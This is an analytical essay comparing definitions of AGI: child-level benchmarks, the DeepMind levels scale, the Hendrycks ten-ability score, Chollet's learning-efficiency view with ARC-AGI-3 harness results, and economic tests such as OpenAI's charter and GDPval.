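GPT-4 sometimes failed when researchers changed the story. Some researchers attribute these failures to gaps in its knowledge of the physical world. If the bag in the story is transparent, the character can see what is inside, but a model trained only on text has no experience of seeing through things. On this account, the model can track beliefs but gets the facts of the situation wrong. That may be a good defense of its understanding of beliefs, but it is a weaker defense of the claim that the model is child-level, because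 a six-year-old knows that people can see through a transparent bag.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so these results can't establish how current models would perform. That same month, Akpan (2023) reported in *Human babies still show more common sense than AI* that infants had outperformed the algorithms that New York University psychologists tested on common-sense psychology. In 2023, there was therefore evidence both for and against the claim that machines understood people as well as children do.

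### Exploration, and Gopnik's view of childhood

Psychologists study how children discover causes with a "blicket detector," a box that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The child has to find out which objects are blickets and whether the box follows a disjunctive rule, where any single blicket turns it on, or a conjunctive rule, where it takes two together.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language models reliably worked out disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. The paper reports that adults have the same bias, while young children explore without it. The models' adult-like bias was a weakness on this task.

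Blickets may also appear in the models' training data, since psychologists have published on them for over two decades. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) guards against this by calling the objects "nexioms." It gave GPT-5 and five other models the same choice of actions as the human participants, but those participants were all adults, so the experiment can't show whether the newer models explore like children.

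Gopnik thinks children evolved to explore, and she does not regard them as weaker adults. Adults feed and protect them, so they can try things that have no immediate use, while adults mostly have to use what they already know. Experience helps adults find the usual cause of something quickly, but it can also keep them from considering an unusual one. If Gopnik is right, a model could approach adult performance without getting any closer to a child's.

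A defender of the child-level standard could reply that adults have general intelligence despite their bias, so a machine doesn't need to explore like a child to have it. That is a fair point about general intelligence, but it relies on the machine's resemblance to an adult and gives up the claim that the machine matches a child.

### Learning from less

Most children understand about 300 words by the age of two and more than 1,000 by four, according to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*. Children learn these words from far less language than a model does. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tries to close this gap by limiting competitors to the amount of text a child might realistically encounter. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives the limits as 100 million words in one track and 10 million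 in another.

A child who hears 20,000 words a day, or 7.3 million a year, will have heard 10 million words at about 16 months and 100 million, the larger BabyLM limit, shortly before her fourteenth birthday. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Even at two tokens per word, that is 7.75 trillion words, or 77,500 times the larger BabyLM limit. The child would need more than a million years to hear that many. For the next version, Kimi K2.5, Moonshot added about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026).

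This ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. A word count leaves out what a child learns by seeing, touching and tasting things. Large models also learn much that no child knows, including programming and college-level science, so the ratio doesn't show how much text a model would need just to talk like a four-year-old.

The BabyLM contest comes closer to answering that question. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that more than half of the text the organizers supply is transcribed or scripted speech, and that about 40 percent comes from sources intended or suitable for children. But the contest mainly tests grammar, and a child who speaks grammatically can also do many other things.

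*BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) tests the reasoning of these small models with classic child psychology experiments converted to text. Larger models did better, but all of them remained far from revising their hypotheses flexibly, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*. Dhole suggests that the false-belief and blicket experiments might work better with images or other input rather than text, as they do with children.

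Other researchers have trained models on a child's experience instead of a child's quantity of text. Scientific American describes a model that learned the meanings of words from video from a camera worn on one child's head. The model had none of the built-in expectations about language that some scientists had thought children needed to learn words so quickly. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) provides more video of this kind and reports that children learn far more from limited data than current algorithms do. In 2026 Lin, Rust and colleagues announced a new competition to learn language from the kind of video that infants experience, so the problem remains open.

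### Moravec's paradox and the body

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, which is why they feel effortless to us. Abstract reasoning evolved much more recently and feels difficult to us, but it isn't necessarily difficult for a machine.

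Gemini's results in January 2026 fit the paradox well. It scored 92.8 percent on a test of college-level questions in 30 subjects, but 49.7 percent on puzzles that Chen and colleagues had based on books and tests for children. The later scores suggest that the gap in perception can close quickly. They don't measure movement, because the models only answered questions about still pictures.

A list of tasks that involve only text makes the child-level standard much easier to meet. The researchers gave ConceptNet only half of the intelligence test, leaving out the half in which children draw, solve puzzles and remember things. On a ten-task list for a six-year-old, for example, a chatbot could follow a story, explain a joke, count to a hundred, guess what a friend believes and describe a birthday party. It has no hands or feet, so it would fail the other five tasks: tying shoelaces, catching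 a ball, pouring a drink, building a tower and crossing a room full of toys.

People who think intelligence doesn't require a body would drop the last five. This might be reasonable for an adult, since many adults spend their working day at a computer. But much of what a preschooler can do is physical, so the younger the child, the more the result depends on whether physical tasks count. Choosing a younger child can therefore make the standard harder for a machine to meet.

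### Where the claim holds

The claim that AI is already child-level is strongest for tasks that involve only words. Kimi K3 gets 93.5 percent on graduate-level science questions, which no ordinary twelve-year-old could do. This is indirect evidence, since the questions don't test common sense or an understanding of other people. GPT-4's trouble with altered stories is a reason to test those abilities separately.

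On tasks with still pictures, the best model had just about reached the level of a three-year-old by January 2026. By July, models with tools scored above the six-year-olds and about as high as the twelve-year-olds, though the comparison is rough. Results on mental rotation and matrix reasoning are evidence against the claim that models match children across the whole age range from five to twelve.

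The claim fails if the machine has to learn from as little data as a child does. It also fails for any chatbot if the list includes physical tasks. Neither BabyVision nor LEVANTE-bench addresses whether a robot running one of these models could do what a six-year-old does in a day.

None of these studies measured general ability, which is what the child-level standard refers to. Each tested a few abilities, and the models and the children's ages often differed between studies. A proper test would compare one system with children of one age on language, vision, understanding other people's beliefs, exploration and learning. It would also either include physical tasks or explicitly exclude them.

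## Definitions based on adult cognition and on learning

Comparing machines with adults avoids the need to choose an age, but a definition must still specify which adults, which tasks, and how many of those tasks the machine must do well. One group of researchers answered these questions with a scale of levels, and another with a score out of 100. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, would measure how efficiently a system learns instead of how much it can do.

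### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). The group worked at Google DeepMind and included Shane Legg. A later version of the paper renamed the fourth level, originally called "Virtuoso."

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
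|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

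"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, they are adults who are literate and fluent in English. A given percentile of skilled adults is therefore harder to reach than the same percentile of all adults. If one adult in five can program, a system that matches the median programmer is better than half of the programmers and all of the non-programmers, or 90 percent of adults.

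A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated these systems "Emerging AGI" overall. If a model is Competent at 30 tasks out of 100 and Emerging at the other 70, raising it to Expert at those 30 doesn't change its overall level.

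Morris and colleagues didn't specify what percentage of tasks counts as "most" in their scale, but they expected it to be very high, though less than 100, since people also fail at some things. They also didn't propose a set of tasks. A system that was Competent at 70 tasks out of 100 would be Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, and Emerging AGI if it means 90 percent. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. The DeepMind proposal of March 2026 is more definite, since it sets a minimum for every faculty it lists.

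The scale is useful for comparing other definitions. Morris and colleagues assign the Emerging level (Level 1) to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived, the Exceptional level to OpenAI's charter, and the Competent level to several other well-known definitions. Two people can therefore agree that a model is at Level 1 and disagree about whether it is AGI. Readers could also easily take the name "Emerging AGI" to mean that AGI has emerged.

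Morris and colleagues require that a system can learn new skills and knows when to ask for help, because no developer can prepare a system for every task. They do not require a body, consciousness or actual use in the economy. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, since people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool.

### The ten abilities of a well-educated adult

The second approach replaces levels with a score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence to decide which abilities to include. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and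 memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate their score in four steps:

1. They choose ten broad abilities, leaving out physical ones such as movement and touch.
2. They give each ability 10 points out of 100.
3. They divide those points among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for remembering things exactly.
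4. They describe tasks for each narrow ability, adapted from tests for people, and award points according to how well the system does them. A system that gets all 100 points is AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
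| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Its scores for storing new memories, retrieving old ones and working quickly did not improve. Both models got none of the 4 retrieval points awarded for not making things up.

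Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a total of 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area they test, which is more than a college degree requires. A lawyer who has forgotten her calculus would lose 2 points. The total is not a percentile, so GPT-5's 57 percent doesn't mean that it did better than 57 percent of adults. The tests are in English and include some culturally specific knowledge.

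Anyone can read the descriptions, test a model with the best materials available and publish a score. Because the questions aren't fixed, it is harder for a company to raise its model's score by training on them, but two graders may score the same model differently.

The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for any model released in 2026. Newer models probably do better in vision, judging by the rise in BabyVision scores during the year. Much higher ARC-AGI scores would add little to the total, because those puzzles count toward on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was only 3 points short of the maximum. A model that couldn't store new memories would score at most 90 percent. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year.

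### What the total hides

Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 on each of ten abilities, and another scores 10 on nine of them and 0 on long-term memory storage. Both get 90 percent overall. The first is slightly below the standard on every ability. The second can do excellent work one day but has to be told again the next day who its employer is. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about the second case, which they compare to amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

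Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product, is stricter because a very low score pulls it down sharply. GPT-5 scores 16 percent by the geometric mean and 58 percent by the ordinary average (Fourati's figure is a point higher than the published total). Fourati's own measure averages the results of a range of methods, from the ordinary average to ones stricter than the geometric mean. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent.

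The 16 percent depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1 percent instead, the published scores would give a geometric mean of about 39 percent, more than twice as high, even though a test can hardly distinguish an ability of 1 percent from one of almost nothing.

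Fourati also points out that 24 percent is close to the 18 percent that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's puzzles. That is weak support, since ARC-AGI-2 tests only one kind of reasoning. His better argument is that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole, though how much depends on the job. A model without long-term memory can translate a letter but can't manage a project for six months.

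The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all ten equally to emphasize breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 44 percent if memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally. It would score 74 percent if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 percent each and the other seven shared the rest equally. Defensible weights could therefore support either the view that AGI is close or the view that it is far away.

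An equally weighted score also depends on how one divides cognition into abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) lists long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability in its description of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and given the resulting nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61 percent.

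These choices don't make the score arbitrary. As Aguilera Briones notes, the theory is older than the dispute about AGI, and it fixes the list of abilities before anyone tests a system, so a company can't pass by choosing the abilities its model is good at. The theory gives less guidance on how to weight the abilities or adapt the tests to machines, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to decide that themselves. It also describes how abilities vary among people, who tend to do well on one kind of test if they do well on others. GPT-5 doesn't fit that pattern, since it got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

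Developers can hide a model's weakness by compensating with one of its strengths, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion." A model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time it answers. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they think it fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. A model that can't reliably recall facts can search for them. These methods may be good enough for many purposes, but someone who mistakes them for the missing ability may expect AGI too soon.

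### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Storing new information is worth 10 points out of 100 in *A Definition of AGI*. For Chollet, learning is what intelligence consists of. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that developers can give a system almost any amount of skill at a known task if they build in enough knowledge or provide enough training. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking three things into account:

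- Priors, meaning what the system knows at the start.
- Experience, meaning how much practice or data it gets.
- Generalization difficulty, meaning how far the test differs from what it has practiced.

Suppose two people learn a new card game to the same standard, one after 20 games and the other after 2,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. That conclusion would be unfair if the first player had played a similar game for years and so started with more knowledge. If the test used only hands that both had already practiced, it would measure their memory rather than their ability to play new hands.

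Chen and his colleagues' chess example suggests that they would disregard the difference in learning time. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, takes a middle position. One speaker doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. The more useful measure depends on the question. An employer who wants a model to do the same task every day needs to know how skilled it is at that task, while one whose tasks change every month also needs to know how quickly it learns.

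### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

Chollet gave each of the first ARC-AGI puzzles its own rule and only a few examples, so that memorized answers would be useless. In the first public contest, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20 percent of the puzzles. Developers eventually found a way around the design. A company can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions, until few of the real puzzles are unfamiliar to the model.

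The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, thinks this happened, intentionally or not. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles that represent colors as numbers. The model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it which number stood for which color.

The foundation responded with a set of small video games. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games test this on a small scale. The player sees a grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games require only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Most of the games are private, and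 these differ by design from the 25 public ones.

The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions people take by the number the AI takes and squaring the result. If people take 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 gets 100 percent, one that takes 20 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more because they require what the player learned earlier. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them, and the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

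In *ARC-AGI-3*, "people can solve all of them" means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The foundation kept only games that met this standard. The human action count is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. A score of 100 percent therefore represents a successful player, and an AI can outperform the average tester without reaching it.

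The score also measures only one kind of efficiency, the number of actions taken. The foundation chose actions because they allow a direct comparison between people and machines, but a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. The score doesn't account for what the model learned in training, either. Chollet's definition requires a fair comparison of priors and experience, and the foundation tries to provide one by making the games unfamiliar. That prevents a model from using a memorized solution, but it doesn't make the model's priors and experience equal to a person's.

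### The same model with two harnesses

At first the foundation tested every model with the same bare interface, because it held that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task and had evidence that such help could give misleading results. Researchers it hired built harnesses around three of the public games, without access to the full public set, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on that full set. With a harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but stayed at 0 on another.

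OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the bare interface was holding models back. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model reasons privately before each move, and the interface deleted that reasoning as soon as the model had acted. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the record grew too long, the interface deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized long records. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but these are general settings that it also uses in its products.

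*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses when OpenAI released it in September. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it decides to write down. With the "Provider Adapter" harness, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves and compresses long records. Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

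Those two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced 99.9 percent, the standard harness gave 54.8 percent, so the harness made a 45-point difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when reasoning was turned off. It adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement in a short time.

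Definitions of AGI usually refer to "a system" or "a model" as if its boundaries were obvious. Astra's results leave at least three possibilities for what counts as the system: the model with a minimal interface, the model with the memory features its developer built for it, or the model with any tools that anyone can add. TNW argues that OpenAI sells a model but got its best score with an assembled system. That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI says it uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and other developers can use them too.

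There is a good case for counting the adapter as part of the system. A person playing one of these games remembers why she made her last move, and nobody would call that outside help. The adapter contains no advice about the games. Others may prefer the standard harness because it tests all companies' models the same way, and because a general intelligence ought to be able to decide what to write down. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and says it expects a future AGI to succeed with the standard harness.

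Neither harness shows that Astra has the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked. The adapter helps the model remember its reasoning during one game. It doesn't test whether what the model learns today will improve its performance next month, which is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by memory storage. By their reasoning, compressing a long record might be another capability contortion.

Astra learned efficiently by the test's own measure. With the adapter and the most reasoning, it took fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 percent of levels. But the adapter run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so success at them is limited evidence that Astra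 can learn to solve open-ended problems, as people do.

### Whether humans are general

All these definitions take people as the example of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people are specialized, and that we think otherwise only because we can't see which abilities we lack. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, such as moving around and recognizing things. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he can't compete with an ordinary chess program, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Yann LeCun, one of the four researchers, had already expressed a similar view.

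Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate, and nobody thinks people can do that. Hassabis claimed that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, so it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

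Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither universal intelligence nor this kind of generality. Even if a brain with unlimited time and memory could learn anything, real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They are right that the comparison with a Turing machine doesn't prove much, since an ordinary laptop could also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, and it isn't generally intelligent. Their chess example shows that Carlsen's skill has a limit, but it doesn't show that people lack generality, which concerns the range of things someone can do. Carlsen can also cook dinner, learn a language and comfort a friend, and the program that beats him can't do any of these. A definition can call people general in this sense without claiming that they can solve every problem.

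Goldfeder and colleagues say the dispute is about more than a word, because the word affects what researchers try to build. Aiming to copy humans, they argue, would exclude useful things that humans can't do. They also think that specialized systems usually outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources has to divide them among its tasks. They therefore think that one AI should predict how proteins fold and a different one should fold laundry.

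Their alternative goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence," is a system that can learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. Like Chollet's standard, this one is based on learning, but its threshold is much higher. A system that learned every job as quickly and as well as a typical adult would meet Chollet's standard for AGI but not this one, because it would not outperform the best people.

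Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks, which they consider more practical than testing an endless list of skills. A tester would still have to choose the tasks, and the proposal leaves open how to decide which ones are useful. The tester would also have to define "fast". Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games but cost far more to run, so how it compares with people depends on whether the tester counts actions or money.

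## Definitions based on economically valuable work

Economic definitions of AGI test a machine on paid work. They require deciding which work counts and how much of it the machine must be able to do, but not which mental abilities make up intelligence or how to weight them.

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test," which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do. Researchers could track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces his sample of jobs, which includes computer programmers, paralegals and proofreaders, but also dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides and marriage counselors. Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that machines would never do all of these jobs. He replied that human-level AI implies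 being able to do them all, since humans do.

According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson relaxed the test later in his article. Machines only had to be able to replace workers, whether or not they actually did, partly because many jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy whip manufacturing had. The relaxed test therefore counts abilities that nobody uses. For example, a machine that could do a hotel receptionist's job gets credit for it even if the hotel keeps its human receptionist because guests like her.

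MIRI suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each important job, such as the written and driving tests for truck drivers. Probably no single person could pass a long list of these exams, so the test compares one machine with the whole workforce. MIRI defends this comparison by arguing that an unusually able person might pass nearly all of the exams if she could spend a lifetime training for each, and that an AGI should train much faster.

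That defense assumes that one system learns all the jobs, but a company could also pass the exams with a thousand narrow programs, one for each job. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any job. An exam that grades only finished work can't distinguish such a system from a collection of narrow programs.

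### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Outperforming humans is a higher standard than Nilsson's, which required only that machines do jobs acceptably. The rest of OpenAI's definition is largely open to interpretation.

OpenAI doesn't specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. A model that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct isn't highly autonomous, however good its drafts are, but senior lawyers also correct junior lawyers' contracts. A fair standard might be that the system needs no more supervision than a person in the same job. The plural "systems" also leaves it unclear whether one system has to do all the work or a collection of specialized systems would qualify.

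"Humans" could mean people in general or the people who do the job. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, so outperforming randomly chosen people isn't very interesting. One of his readers adds that human ability depends on tools. A mathematician does better with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software. If she may also use AI, the AI has to outperform a person who is using that same AI.

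"Most" in OpenAI's definition literally means more than half, but Todd takes the definition to require that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. A system that did 60 percent of all work better than people would meet the definition as OpenAI worded it, but not as Todd reads it.

OpenAI's definition doesn't exclude physical work, whereas METR's does, so OpenAI's seems to cover nursing, cooking and construction. It is unclear whether it also covers unpaid work that has economic value, such as looking after one's own children. Unlike the definition of HLMI, OpenAI's doesn't mention cost, so a machine that outperforms workers could count even if it costs ten times as much.

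OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." This is closer to a cognitive standard, since a system could be smarter than people without being able to hold a job. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Sam Altman published that year deal more with the present and less with a future AGI than the charter did.

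### A million dollars and a remote worker

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in 2023 that measures earnings instead of counting tasks. A machine gets $100,000 and must make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. To succeed honestly, it would have to find a product, deal with suppliers, advertise and respond to competitors. Suleyman thought a machine that could do this would be very capable but would still fall short of AGI.

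The test has a clear result, but a single success wouldn't prove much. A fair bet that returns ten times the stake turns $100,000 into $1 million one time in ten, without any business skill. If ten machines each made such a bet, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 percent. A tester would need to run many trials and watch how the machine made its money. Even a machine that succeeded regularly would show only that it was good at one kind of business.

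The "drop-in remote worker" is a broader standard. Todd attributes the phrase to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used it in *Situational Awareness* for an AI that a company could hire to do almost any remote job, including scientific research. The standard excludes physical work and sets a clear human benchmark, the person the company would otherwise have hired. "Drop-in" implies that the company doesn't have to reorganize its work around the AI. A system that needs someone to divide every project into small, fully explained tasks would not qualify, even if it did each task perfectly.

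### What "most" counts

"Most work" could mean most tasks, most jobs, most hours or most wages, and the choice can change whether a machine counts as AGI. For example, if an economy had only five tasks and a machine did three of them better than people, it would outperform people at most tasks, but those three might not account for most jobs, hours or wages.

| Task | Hours per week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | Machine does it better |
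|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 20 | $15 | $300 | Yes |
| Customer email | 20 | $20 | $400 | Yes |
| Translation | 15 | $20 | $300 | Yes |
| Nursing | 25 | $40 | $1,000 | No |
| Project management | 20 | $45 | $900 | No |
| Total | 100 | | $2,900 | |

The machine outperforms people at 60 percent of the tasks, which take up 55 percent of the hours. But those tasks account for only $1,000 of the $2,900 in wages, or 34 percent. The machine is AGI if "most" means most tasks or most hours, but not if it means most wages.

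Leaving out physical work changes the result again. Without nursing, the total wage bill is $1,900 and the machine's share rises to 53 percent, so it now passes when measured by wages as well, though its abilities haven't changed.

Counting jobs could produce another answer. If every office worker divides her week among data entry, email, translation and project management, the machine can do most of each worker's work but no one's whole job. It can't do the nurses' job either, so it meets the definition when we count tasks or hours but scores zero when we count jobs.

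Wages seem to be the closest measure of "economically valuable" work because they reflect what employers will pay for it. However, wages also depend on how many people can do a job, licensing, and bargaining power. Under a wage-based definition, whether a machine counted as AGI would depend partly on how well people in particular jobs, such as nurses, were paid.

### When the work changes

Once a machine takes over a task, people usually stop spending most of their time on it. Suppose the machine in the five-task economy does data entry, email and translation for a tenth of what people used to charge, or $100 a week. The workers move into nursing and project management, where demand has doubled, and into the new task of checking the machine's output. Wages for the old tasks stay the same.

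| Work people do now | Hours per week | Weekly wages |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 50 | $2,000 |
| Project management | 40 | $1,800 |
| Checking the machine's output, at $30 an hour | 10 | $300 |
| Total | 100 | $4,100 |

The machine still does the tasks that took 55 of 100 hours on the original list, but it does only three of the six tasks on the new list, which isn't most. Its work accounts for $100 of the $4,200 in total spending, or about 2 percent, and it does none of the work that now takes people 100 hours. A machine could therefore qualify as AGI one year and no longer qualify ten years later without getting worse.

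Freezing the list at a base year avoids this but can make the definition too easy to meet. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. By a list from that year, tractors and harvesters would do a large part of all economically valuable work, but nobody thinks they are generally intelligent. Updating the list every year makes the definition stricter. If people keep moving to work the machine can't do, it may not outperform them at most of their current work until there is almost no other work left for them to move to, so "most" comes close to meaning "all."

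Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remote Labor Index*, a test of AI on freelance projects, that AI differs from earlier machines in this respect. Electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but couldn't do the new jobs those people retrained for. An AI that could do all current remote work, and hadn't just specialized in the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. This is a good argument about a system that can do all of this work, but it is weaker for one that can do most of it, because the new jobs may require abilities the system lacked for the old ones.

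Freelance work is already changing. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that the data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million projects on the freelance platform Upwork in 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. In the first quarter of 2026, contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90 percent from a year earlier, while their average value fell 13 percent. The widespread decline could have causes other than AI, but Upwork's managers said that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also found that clients were combining tasks in new ways. A list of freelance tasks from a few years ago would therefore miss some of what clients now pay for.

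People may also keep jobs that a machine does better. Foresight Institute cites the law of comparative advantage, which economists attribute to David Ricardo. Suppose a machine translates ten times as fast as a person and nurses twice as fast. If there aren't enough machines for both jobs, it makes sense to use them for translation and keep employing the person as a nurse. Employment figures therefore can't show whether a machine meets OpenAI's definition, which is another reason to test ability directly, as Nilsson eventually proposed. In *Import AI 464*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) sees the economic question as how the growth of AI's abilities compares with the growth of people's comparative advantage.

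### GDPval

OpenAI built a test called GDPval to measure how well models do economically valuable tasks. It started with the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product and chose 44 occupations in them (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. A task might be to produce a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering blueprint, and comes with any files needed.

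Experts then compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and decide which is better or whether they are equally good. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals when OpenAI released the test in September 2025. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro's work was at least as good as the professionals' in 74 percent of comparisons, and better in 60 percent.

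GPT-5.2 Pro outperformed experienced professionals on these tasks. But the 74 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the economy, or even of these occupations, the model could take over. OpenAI chose only occupations in which people do most of their work on a computer. Each task also consists of one written request and one answer, so a model never has to ask a client to clarify a request or revise its work after a complaint.

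The grading is also uncertain. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that human experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time on part of the test, so a small difference between two models may not mean much.

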